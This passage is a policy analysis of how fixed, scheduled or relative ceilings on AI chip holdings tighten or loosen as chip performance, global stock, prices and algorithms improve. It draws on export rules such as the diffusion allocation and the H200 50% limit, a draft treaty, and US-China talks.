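Once the parties have agreed on weights, they can add up the chips that exist today, but chips keep improving. People disagree about whether a fixed ceiling then becomes stricter or looser, and each side is right about a different quantity. Some say the ceiling gets stricter each year, because the holder may own fewer and fewer chips and falls behind everyone without a ceiling. Others say it gets looser, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power.

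### Four quantities

Suppose a treaty caps a holder's total performance at C, measured in TPP. Four quantities depend on C, and each also changes as one other number grows.

| Quantity | Formula | Number that grows | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips allowed | C ÷ p | p, performance per chip | falls |
| Share of the world's stock | C ÷ s | s, total performance of all AI chips | falls |
| Effective capability | C × a | a, algorithmic efficiency | rises |
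| Cost of filling the ceiling | C ÷ d | d, performance per dollar | falls |

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much developers get out of a given amount of computing, compared with a starting year. If it rises from 1 to 3, the holder's chips can do work that would have taken three times as many chips in the starting year.

If chips become twice as fast, a holder allowed half as many can still do the same amount of computation. The cost of filling the allowance also falls. A holder that could always afford to fill it saves money, while a poorer one may eventually reach the ceiling for the first time.

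A ceiling of N chips, by contrast, loosens as chips improve. It permits a total performance of N × p, where p is the performance of one chip, and this total grows with every generation even if nobody changes the treaty.

### The 790 million TPP ceiling in newer chips

The US country allocation of 790 million TPP is a useful test case because critics began converting it into numbers of newer chips within weeks of its publication. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Harithas (2025) used SemiAnalysis figures to express three of the rule's limits in B200s and GB300s, then estimated how many 2027 chips each limit would allow.

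| Limit | H100s | B200s | GB300s | Chips of 2027 (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country allocation | 50,000 | 21,987 | 13,192 | 6,373 |
| Company with an approved data centre, by end of 2027 | 319,874 | 140,666 | 84,400 | 40,773 |
| Small buyer, per year | 1,700 | 742 | 449 | 217 |

For the last column, Harithas assumed that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, a rate he took from Epoch AI. His 2027 numbers are the GB300 numbers divided by 2.07, which is about two years of growth at that rate. He warned that NVIDIA's gains might be larger or smaller, and might come earlier or later, than he assumed.

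Harithas projected that a 2027 chip would have a TPP of about 124,000. Rubin has a TPP of 140,000, according to its preliminary specifications, and Epoch AI noted that NVIDIA had started shipping it by October 2026. The country allocation would therefore cover only about 5,640 of the newest chips, a year earlier than Harithas expected.

His step from the B200 to the GB300 is less reliable. Dividing the total TPP of 50,000 H100s by his chip numbers gives 36,000 per B200 and 60,000 per GB300, a ratio of 1.67. The GB300's extra FP4 speed accounts for a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of 1.11 arises because 36,000 matches the lower of NVIDIA's two official ratings, while 60,000 matches the higher. None of the increase comes from faster 8-bit arithmetic.

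As a result, the computing power that the allocation gives a developer working in 8 bits falls for one generation and then recovers. The 50,000 H100s and the 21,987 B200s have the same total FP8 performance. The 13,192 GB300s have a third less, but the total for 5,640 Rubins is back at the original level because Rubin's TPP is as high in FP8 as in FP4.

A ceiling of 50,000 chips would instead have loosened as chips improved. It allows 50,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s, about 190,000 by TPP or 126,000 by 8-bit performance if they are GB300s, and about 442,000 by either measure if they are Rubins. The two ceilings were identical when the H100 was the standard chip, but for a holder who buys Rubins, the chip count allows almost nine times as much performance.

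### How fast chips improve

Estimates of annual growth in performance per chip range from about 1.4 to 1.8 times. Harithas used a doubling time of 1.9 years, which is equivalent to 1.44 times a year, and Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.3 years gives slightly less. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck from an investment firm, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 1.6 for the chips in leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025. At the top of the range, Epoch AI reports that a GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of NVIDIA's P100 from 2016, which is growth of about 1.8 times a year. From the H100 to Rubin, performance grew 1.4 times a year in FP16 and 1.7 times in FP8, so the choice of number format alone can account for most of the range.

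Bandwidth per chip grew by a factor of 1.6 a year from the H100 to Rubin, but Epoch AI's long-run doubling time of 4.1 years implies a factor of only 1.2. The number of chips allowed under a bandwidth ceiling would therefore probably fall more slowly than the number allowed under a TPP ceiling, so the bandwidth ceiling could have little effect on holders subject to both. If the two ceilings were set at the total TPP and total bandwidth of 50,000 H100s, the TPP ceiling would allow 13,167 B300s and the bandwidth ceiling about 20,900. A holder who bought only B300s would never reach the bandwidth ceiling.

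### How fast the world's stock grows

The world's stock of AI computing power grows much faster than the performance of a single chip, because companies also buy more chips each year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times a year in 2023. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In an older series that covers only NVIDIA chips, available computing power had grown 2.3 times a year since 2019.

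Most of these figures describe sales. If sales grow at a steady rate and few chips leave service, the stock of chips eventually grows at the same rate, though it may grow faster or slower at first. Epoch AI estimated that the stock tripled in 2025. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests that the apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull before Rubin sales appear in NVIDIA's accounts.

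### How fast computing gets cheaper

The best data are on price. Epoch AI divided the total TPP of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

At early 2023 prices, 790 million TPP would have cost about $1.4 billion, but by the end of 2025 it cost about $560 million. Both figures cover only chips, not servers or buildings. Newer chips also lower the allocation's combined power rating, from 35 megawatts with H100s to 18 megawatts with B300s.

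Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. If a treaty took effect just before a new generation of chips, the cost of reaching its ceiling would fall much faster than average.

A ceiling on chip count becomes more expensive to fill as chips improve, because newer chips cost more. At the prices Epoch AI uses, 50,000 H100s cost $1.3 billion in 2025 and 50,000 B300s cost about $2.15 billion.

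### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of the four rates to estimate, and it has the largest effect. One approach starts from the price of a fixed level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI to track the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. For frontier models, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

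Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware. Dividing by Epoch AI's 1.49 leaves 3.4 to 6.7 times a year. This is only a rough estimate of algorithmic progress, and several things could make it too high:

- Competition also lowers prices, by reducing sellers' profits.
- TPP per dollar leaves out improvements in memory and in the links between chips, so some of the remaining gain is really hardware.
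- Developers may tune models to popular tests, which makes a given score cheaper without making the model equally good at other work.

The figure could also be too low for some tasks. Epoch AI found that the cost of running models at a fixed performance level fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, so no single rate suits every use of AI.

A falling price shows that developers can offer an old level of performance with a smaller or more efficient model, but producing that model may have taken a great deal of computing. For example, they may have first trained a larger model and used its output to teach the smaller one (a technique called distillation). A holder that is allowed to use models trained by others gets the full benefit of the efficiency gain, while one that must train everything under its own ceiling may get much less.

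### Three years of growth

The next table applies these rates for three years from the end of 2025, when the B300 was the newest of the chips compared here. It assumes that past growth rates continue and that the holder keeps replacing its chips with the newest ones. To calculate the starting share, it treats the allocation as 50,000 H100s and the world total as 15 million H100-equivalents, though Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at "more than" 15 million.

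| Quantity | End of 2025 | Yearly growth used | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips allowed by 790 million TPP | 13,167 | p: 1.4 to 1.8 | 4,800 to 2,300 |
| Share of the world's stock | 0.33% | s: 2.3 to 3.3 | 0.03% to 0.01% |
| Cost of filling the ceiling | $560 million | d: 1.36 to 1.66 | $220 million to $120 million |
| Effective capability | 1 | a: 3.4 to 6.7 | 38 to 300 |
| Chips allowed by a bandwidth ceiling of 167,500 TB/s | 20,900 | bandwidth: 1.2 to 1.6 | 12,600 to 5,100 |
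| H100-equivalents allowed by 50,000 chips | 190,000 | p: 1.4 to 1.8 | 520,000 to 1.1 million |

Only the range for price is a confidence interval. The other ranges come from comparing estimates made in different ways, so the true values could lie outside them. The 15 million figure is uncertain too. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

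The directions of these trends are much more certain than the numbers. A fixed ceiling's share of the world's stock will keep falling as long as that stock grows, and the effective capability it allows will keep rising as long as developers find better methods.

Even a holder at the count ceiling has a falling share of the world's stock. The holder's total performance grows with p, but the stock grows faster because buyers elsewhere add more chips as well as getting better ones. If p grows 1.6 times a year and s 2.5 times, a holder that keeps 50,000 of the newest chips loses about a third of its share each year. After the three years, it has a quarter of its original share, although its total performance has grown fourfold.

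### The complaint that the cap would squeeze importers

The 21,987 B200s do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic as the 50,000 H100s and need fewer servers. Harithas's conversions alone therefore don't support his conclusion that caps which look generous quickly become restrictive, and that this would limit the computing available to the countries concerned.

Harithas's own comparison with GPT-4 shows how misleading chip counts can be. OpenAI trained that model on about 25,000 A100s, and Harithas describes 50,000 H100s as roughly more than double that computing power. The allocation has twice as many chips, but by TPP it is 6.3 times as large as the GPT-4 cluster, and that ratio would be the same in 2028.

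The complaint is much stronger when it concerns the holder's position relative to others. In 2024 the largest American cluster, xAI's Colossus, had 100,000 H100s, twice a country allocation. Epoch AI now estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 30 times an allocation. It expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

The gap in training is wider still. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4. An allocation's 50,000 H100s, running at half their FP8 peak, could do that in about four months. But the computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues for three more years, the same chips would need 40 years to complete a leading training run.

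Some importers planned for far more than their allocation. Harithas cites a SemiAnalysis projection that Malaysia would have about 3.5 gigawatts of data centres by 2027, almost half of it suited to the most advanced NVIDIA chips. A full allocation of B300s would draw roughly 37 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, or about 2% of that half. This comparison overstates the cap's effect on Malaysia's data centres as a whole, because foreign companies with their own approvals could have filled some of the remaining capacity. It is more accurate for Malaysian companies without such approval.

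Countries that set their goals in numbers of chips could exceed their allocations as chips improved. According to *Computational Resource Control*, a brief from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, India was planning a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs. Built with H100s, it would have used 20% of India's allocation. With GB300s it would have used 76%, and with Rubins it would have exceeded the allocation by 77%. India would not need 10,000 Rubins to do the work it had planned for 10,000 H100s. But governments announce such projects years in advance, and an official who budgeted for a number of chips could find that the same number of newer chips exceeds the allocation.

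MP-IDSA nevertheless thought that most of the countries concerned needed less computing than the caps allowed. For those countries, the cap in early 2025 was a concern for the future, and how soon it would have limited them depended on how fast their demand grew. A country that used a tenth of its allocation and doubled its use every year would have reached the limit in a little over three years.

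The squeeze may also have been intentional. According to Harithas, the rule aimed to keep these countries at least a generation behind the leading AI developers. A fixed ceiling does this without further decisions, as long as the leaders have no ceiling themselves. This would be a serious defect in a treaty between rivals who both want to keep their relative positions.

### The worry that the same ceiling permits more each year

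People who want to keep AI below a certain level of capability have the opposite concern, because they care less about how a holder compares with others than about what its chips can do. For them, the relevant row of the projection is effective capability, where even the lowest figure is a 38-fold increase.

If that figure also applied to training, the holder who needed four months to match Grok 4 in 2025 could do it in about three days in 2028. The actual speedup may well be smaller, because the figure is for running models. Even if training efficiency only doubled each year, though, the run would take about two weeks.

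DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known example of such a gain. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 analysis of US AI policy, describes R1 as comparable to o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had introduced only four months earlier. DeepSeek charged about 4% as much for it. Profit margins explain some of the difference. But even if three-quarters of OpenAI's price was profit, the top of the range Rhodium Group mentions, DeepSeek's price was less than a sixth of OpenAI's cost of running o1.

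In an analysis of a possible computing shortage, Epoch AI expects efficiency to improve fast enough that smaller, cheaper models will soon match today's best ones. It presents this as good news for everyday users, who could keep their current level of service even if computing became scarce. The same improvement would make it harder for a treaty to prevent certain capabilities, because developers would need less computing to reach them.

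Hardware improvements that a performance ceiling does not measure add to the effect. The growth figures from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index imply that each unit of 8-bit performance became about 1.8 times as useful for running AI agents within a year. A holder that replaced its chips while staying at a fixed 8-bit ceiling could expect a similar gain. A separate ceiling on bandwidth would prevent some of that gain.

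Rhodium Group argues that better algorithms complement large amounts of computing rather than replace it, because developers with more chips adopt the same methods and build more powerful models. This is a good reply to the claim that DeepSeek made export controls pointless, since the controls are about relative advantage. But it doesn't address the worry about absolute capability. A model that can help somebody build a weapon is still dangerous even if a richer developer has a better one, unless that developer uses the better model for defence.

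The disagreement is therefore about what the ceiling is for. While others grow, the same number in the treaty becomes a stricter limit on the holder if the aim is to preserve a balance between rivals, but a looser one if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability out of reach.

### How wider limits would change the rates

These projections assume that the rest of the world keeps acquiring chips as before. That was a fair assumption for the US allocations, which did not limit purchases by the United States and its closest partners. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI. If a treaty capped every major holder, the world's stock would stop growing once they all reached their limits. Each holder's share would then stay constant, so the ceiling would not tighten as it does when only some holders are capped.

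Limits on chip production would slow growth in the total stock of chips even if holders had no ceilings. They would probably also raise prices, because more buyers would compete for each chip, so buying enough chips to reach a ceiling might become more expensive instead of cheaper. If the limits also covered new designs, performance per chip would level off. Production limits would therefore remove most of the reasons to call a fixed ceiling too tight. The main reason to call it too loose would remain, because developers could keep improving their algorithms on the chips they had.

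Restricting research is the direct way to slow algorithmic progress. If restrictions slowed it from 3.4-fold to 1.5-fold a year, effective capability would grow about 3.4-fold in three years instead of 38-fold. Such restrictions would be hard to enforce, since algorithms are easy to copy and a holder under a ceiling can use methods others have published. DeepSeek, for example, released R1's weights along with details of how it trained the model.

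A ceiling on every developer's chips might slow research on algorithms even without a separate rule restricting that research. Rhodium Group notes that developers with more computing can run more experiments and test more demanding designs. With fewer chips, they would presumably find improvements more slowly, although scarcity would also give them a stronger reason to look for ways to use less computing. Recent rates of algorithmic progress come from a period when computing expanded rapidly, so they are a poor guide to how fast algorithms would improve if it didn't.

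Until there is better evidence, the parties can at least compare the ceilings their different aims would require. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a holder who wants to keep its 2025 share needs a ceiling of about 12 billion TPP by the end of 2028. The parties would have to cut the ceiling to about 21 million TPP, or 1,300 H100s, to hold effective capability constant, even at the projection's slowest rate of algorithmic progress.

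## Fixed numbers, schedules and relative shares

The ceiling the parties first sign will be wrong within a few years, whether it is 12 billion TPP in 2028 or 21 million. They can amend it, write future values into the treaty, let a technical body revise it, or define it as a share of a quantity that changes, such as another country's chip stock. US export policy includes examples of amendments, schedules and shares, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets up a technical body.

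### Amending the number

The United States spent a decade amending a limit on computer exports. It measured each computer's performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, its rules sorted countries into four tiers, the third of which included China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters could initially sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in third-tier countries without a licence. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised that limit five times.

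| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit did not change for almost four years, then rose 27-fold in two and a half. Over the whole period, it grew by an average factor of about 1.7 a year, matching the growth in FP8 performance per chip from the H100 to Rubin. Amendments kept up with the hardware in the long run, but the limit was much stricter in some years than in others.

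Congress had slowed changes to the limit with a 1997 law that required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above a set performance level to the third tier. The president could raise that level only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days, which Congress later cut to 60. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, found the justifications weak because they relied on how widely available faster computers were and did not properly assess what foreign militaries could do with them. The auditors also objected that a buyer could get around the limit by linking many computers that each stayed below it.

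In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP):

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second)

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) gives a weight of 0.9 to vector processors, which many purpose-built supercomputers use, and 0.3 to all others. The weights were meant to distinguish these supercomputers from large servers full of ordinary processors, which was hard to do with MTOPS. Raising the MTOPS limit five times had not fixed this problem. The new limit for the third tier was 0.75 weighted teraflops. APP would be a poor unit for AI chips, however, because it ignores the 16-, 8- and 4-bit arithmetic that developers use to train and run models.

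A treaty would be harder to amend than these rules. A single government changed the MTOPS limit, and each change was an increase that exporters welcomed. Amending a treaty would require every party to agree, and any party that benefited from the old limit could refuse.

To hold capability down, an amendment would have to lower the ceiling, and holders would have to give up chips they had paid for. Scher and colleagues point to arms treaties that required similar sacrifices. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to each phase out more than four thousand warheads. But those governments knew the size of the cut when they signed. Under a chip treaty that relied on amendment, governments would have to agree on a new cut every few years.

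### Publishing a schedule

A schedule sets out in advance how a cap will change. The diffusion rule of January 2025 had one for companies with approved data centres. Their allocations rose in steps, and by the end of 2027 a company could have had about 320,000 H100s in a country. BIS said that a three-year roadmap would make the rules predictable for industry while limiting the spread of the most advanced models and largest clusters.

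BIS was less willing to plan ahead for countries. It gave each one a single allocation for the three years and declined to specify any for later years, because national security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing. Those are good reasons to be cautious about any long schedule. BIS did not want to commit itself beyond 2027 even though it could change its own regulation without anyone else's consent.

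No company ever had to comply with the schedule. According to Holland & Knight, the rule that rescinded it in November 2026 also removed the data-centre authorisation that included the company allocations.

The main risk of a schedule is a wrong forecast. Suppose a treaty lets a holder's ceiling grow 2.5-fold a year to keep its share of the world's stock constant. After three years the ceiling is 15.6 times as high. If the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year, the holder's share has fallen by 57%, and if the stock has grown 2.3-fold a year, the share has risen by 28%. The parties could limit the damage by agreeing to reopen the schedule whenever measured growth leaves a certain range, though they would need a measurement they all accept.

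Forecasting is even harder for a schedule meant to hold capability constant. If the parties expect algorithmic efficiency to double each year, they will halve the ceiling each year, and a holder that starts with 50,000 H100s must cut down to 6,250 in three years. If efficiency instead grows 3.4-fold a year, the holder will have almost five times its original effective capability after giving up seven-eighths of its chips.

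Under a falling schedule, holders would also know in advance which chips they will lose. Scher and colleagues consider a staged start to their draft, in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring within 10 days, those with more than 10,000 within the next 30, and smaller ones later. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but according to the draft's commentary, it would also give states more opportunity to hide chips. Holders facing annual cuts would have the same opportunity every year.

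The treaty must also specify what happens after the last date in the schedule. If the final number stays in force, it becomes a fixed ceiling and will drift as other fixed ceilings do. If the ceiling lapses, any party that would prefer not to have one can just wait for it to end.

### Leaving revisions to a technical body

Scher and colleagues divide the work between two bodies. The Executive Council makes policy and at first has only two members, the United States and China. The Coalition Technical Body employs the specialists. The Council appoints the technical body's Director-General for four years, can renew the appointment once, and can recall the Director-General at any time.

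The technical body normally proposes changes through its Director-General, and any Council member can veto them. Decisions that the Council itself initiates need consensus, and without it the existing rule stands.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training runs, the boundaries of restricted research, or the size above which a group of chips needs monitoring. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and here too each member can veto approval.

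The size limit for groups of chips is now 16 H100-equivalents, but according to the commentary it might have to come down to 8. Running at half of their FP8 peak, 8 H100s would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations, the level above which the draft bans training runs. That is twice as long as 16 would take. The draft has no national ceiling that could be revised by the same procedure.

An emergency cut to the limit may have little effect if it lasts only thirty days. When the treaty takes effect, the draft gives parties 120 days to find their larger groups of chips and move them into declared facilities. Moving chips afterwards normally requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. If the Director-General cut the limit to 8 in an emergency, many owners of newly covered groups could still be arranging the move when the cut expired. An emergency limit on training runs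 would work faster, since a developer can stop a run without moving any chips.

The technical body has an advantage over negotiators who write a schedule, because it can examine the models produced in the training runs it monitors. Scher and colleagues expect this to keep the body "somewhat" up to date on algorithmic progress, so that it can adjust the training limits. A body revising a chip ceiling could use the same information instead of guessing years ahead how fast efficiency will grow.

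If the parties used this procedure for national ceilings, the United States and China could each veto changes to their own. The technical body could cut a ceiling for thirty days but could not keep it lower without that country's consent. The parties could reverse the default, so that a revision stands unless every Council member votes it down. But that would let international officials reduce a government's stock of chips, which neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept.

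The technical body would be better suited to deciding how many H100-equivalents each new chip counts for than to setting the ceiling, which governments could keep under their control. The draft already lets the body propose changes to technical definitions, though the emergency power does not cover them. A changed rating can put a holder over its limit, but this matters much less than the choice of ceiling.

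### Half of American sales

A relative ceiling adjusts automatically, without forecasts or votes. The clearest example in force is a volume limit in the January 2026 rule that relaxed controls on chip exports to China. The limit applies in addition to the rule's two-part test of TPP and memory bandwidth. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may be no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The American total counts shipments from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application.

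Because both totals cover the same product, the TPP per chip cancels out. An exporter that has shipped two million chips of one model to American users may send one million to China, however fast the chip is. The rule is a ratio of chip counts expressed in TPP, so it avoids disputes about number formats.

How many chips it allows depends on sales figures that NVIDIA does not publish. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the limit at up to 850,000 H200s. The calculation has three steps:

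1. Epoch AI estimated that NVIDIA had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025. Since the H200 came later than the H100, CNAS infers that about 2 million of them were H200s.
2. CNAS assumes that 85% of those, or 1.7 million, went to users in the United States.
3. Half of 1.7 million is 850,000.

The figures in the first two steps could both be far off. The 85% comes from estimates of where AI supercomputers were located in early 2025, not from H200 sales. The limit would be about 640,000 H200s if NVIDIA had sold 1.5 million instead of 2 million, and about 1.06 million if it had sold 2.5 million. A limit of 850,000 equals 13.5 billion TPP, or 17 times the diffusion rule's country allocation.

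Adding AMD's MI325X would bring the total to nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS estimates that the total would reach 2.3 million if the government also approved the H100 and every other chip the rule newly makes eligible.

The limit hardly rises for an ageing product. American buyers switched to newer chips in early 2025, so their total purchases of H200s have levelled off, and so has the limit, which is half of that total. CNAS points out that if American computing power keeps tripling each year while exports stay fixed, the American lead will widen. The limit would jump if the government made Blackwell chips eligible, because American customers are still buying those in large numbers.

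The exporter supplies the sales figures, and it wants the American total to be high. BIS says it will routinely check what applicants certify, using whatever methods it chooses. An independent laboratory must test the specifications of a sample of chips from every shipment, but no independent party has to confirm the number of chips in American use, which sets the limit. CNAS describes the rule as more a statement of current policy than a hard constraint, because the administration can change it or approve exports above the limit.

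The limit remains untested. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in mid-July 2026, even though more buyers had licences. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, NVIDIA then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

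Beijing has also been an obstacle. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Reuters reporting in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026). That is about 70% of the number CNAS thought the limit would allow. Anyone setting a ceiling on holdings would have to decide whether such chips already count toward China's total.

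The limit still appears to be in place. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) does not list a repeal of the limit among the main changes in the November 2026 rule.

### A tenth of America's computing power

The January rule limits sales of a few products and does not cover the chips that China makes for itself. A two-part proposal from August 2025 would have covered both. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party, made it in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

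The first is a "rolling technical threshold" for individual chips. American companies could sell chips to China only if they were at most marginally better than the best chip China could make in commercially relevant quantities. BIS would define the threshold by TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, using an annual assessment by the US intelligence agencies. The threshold would rise as Chinese chips improved.

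Moolenaar does not say how large a marginal improvement may be or how to combine the four measures, so his letter leaves open whether the H200 or the H20 qualifies. He names Huawei's Ascend 910C as China's leading chip. By the ratings used here, the H200 has about 25% more TPP than the 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. The H20 has less than a fifth of the 910C's TPP but 25% more bandwidth.

This kind of threshold also rewards exaggeration. If Huawei announced a better chip than it could make in quantity and the intelligence agencies believed it, China could import better American chips. The US government can tolerate that risk in its own export policy, where it only has to satisfy itself. In a treaty, the other parties would have to accept a number based on intelligence they could not examine.

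The second part is a limit on China's total computing power, which Moolenaar suggests keeping at or below 10% of America's, counting both the chips China makes and the chips it buys. He criticises earlier controls for being based on kinds of chips and not the overall amount of computing power. BIS would assess each licence by how much the chips would add to China's total.

This is the closest thing to a relative ceiling on a national stock in any official American proposal described here, and it depends on knowing both stocks. Published estimates do not agree on whether China was above or below 10% when Moolenaar wrote:

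| Source | Comparison | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|
| House Select Committee | Huawei's maximum output in 2025 against American chips "this year" | 1.4% |
| Epoch AI data cited by CNAS | Computing power of AI supercomputers, early 2025 | 19% |
| Harithas | Number of AI accelerators, end of 2025 | 32% |

The first row measures a different ratio from the one Moolenaar wants to limit. His letter, citing CSIS for the American figure, compares the 200,000 Ascend chips that the Commerce Department expected Huawei to make in 2025 with about 14 million chips that American companies were deploying that year. Harithas, writing for CSIS, projected that the entire American stock would be 14.3 million chips at the end of 2025. If the letter's figure comes from that projection, the letter compares one year of Chinese production with the total American stock.

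The 19% follows from the regional shares that CNAS quotes, which give the United States 74.4% of the computing power and leave China about 14%. If that figure is right, China was at almost twice the proposed limit from the start. Refusing licences would not have removed China's existing chips, so the ratio could have fallen to 10% only if the American stock grew. If the American stock tripled in a year and China's did not grow, the ratio would fall from 19% to about 6%.

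Estimates of new production are no more certain. CNAS expected China to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone is more than twice that. Officials with access to intelligence may have more accurate estimates, but how much more accurate is unknown.

Errors about the American stock matter just as much. By Epoch AI's estimates, the United States had about 10.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so China's limit would have been about 1.1 million. If that total were wrong by a factor of 1.5, which Epoch AI considers possible for most of its figures, the correct limit could be anywhere from 720,000 to 1.6 million. In a treaty, the two sides would also have opposing interests in the count, because a higher American total would raise China's limit. The United States would have to open its own data centres to inspection to prove its figure.

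A cap set as a share of the American stock does not limit the total, even if the share is measured perfectly. If the American stock grew 2.5-fold a year, a 10% ceiling would allow China about 17 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world at the end of 2025. Such a cap is acceptable for preserving an American lead, which is Moolenaar's aim, but useless for keeping a dangerous capability out of reach, because the leader can raise everyone else's ceiling by buying more chips.

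Binding both countries to the same ratio would not fix this. If China could have at most a tenth of the American stock and the United States at most ten times the Chinese stock, neither could buy a chip without breaking the treaty unless the other bought at the same time. But the two could still expand together without limit. To stop that, the parties would need an absolute ceiling for at least one of them, and one of the other three ways of changing it.

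The January 2026 rule adopted neither part of Moolenaar's proposal. Its limits for individual chips do not change with what Huawei makes, and its 50% share applies to single products. The published summary of the November 2026 rule does not mention a limit on China's total computing power either.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Official talks between the United States and China would be the natural place to discuss a ceiling on both countries, but there is no public sign that the talks have covered one. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that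 the American agenda consisted of exchanging methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He added that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. None of these accounts mentions a limit on either country's stock of chips.

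*A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that American officials had ruled out bargaining over export controls before the AI talks with China. Daniel Remler of CNAS told the newspaper that Chinese officials would certainly raise the controls anyway, because they are the main obstacle to China's progress in AI. The two governments therefore argue about how many chips China may have, but as a matter of American export policy. A mutual ceiling would also require the American government to discuss how many chips the United States may have.

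## How makers and holders respond to the unit, and what inspectors can check

A ceiling only affects what a holder buys once the holder gets close to it. Before that, it makes sense to buy whichever chip does the work most cheaply. At the ceiling, the allowance limits the holder more than money does, so the holder wants chips that do the most work for the allowance they use. Holders will therefore look for chips that are strong in ways the unit doesn't measure, and makers will have a reason to build them.

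### What each unit rewards

The table shows what a holder gets for the allowance one H100 would use. The H100 would score 1 in every column. The figures use each chip's highest TPP in any format and the lower of NVIDIA's two ratings for the B300.

| Chip | Chip count: FP8 performance | Chip count: bandwidth | TPP ceiling: bandwidth | Bandwidth ceiling: FP8 performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 0.13 |
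| H200 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| B300 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 6.6 | 0.74 | 1.35 |

Under a chip count, Rubin is the best choice for both training and text generation. A holder at the ceiling would replace its older chips as fast as it could afford to. If the treaty counted packages, makers would also have a reason to put more dies in each one, as NVIDIA already plans to do with Rubin Ultra.

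Under a TPP ceiling, a holder that mainly generates text would want H20s. A holder that trains in FP8 gets the same performance per unit of TPP from an H100, H200, B200 or Rubin, but a third less from a B300, because a third of that chip's TPP comes from FP4. This holder would choose among the other four by price, power use and the speed of the links between chips, none of which TPP measures.

Under a bandwidth ceiling, the H20 provides the least FP8 performance per unit of allowance and Rubin the most, and makers could widen the gap. If NVIDIA paired Rubin's processor with memory half as fast, each unit of allowance would permit 2.7 times as much FP8 performance as it does with H100s. Separate ceilings on TPP and bandwidth would remove the reward for favoring one over the other, though memory capacity and link speed would still not count against either ceiling.

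### Chips built to fit a threshold

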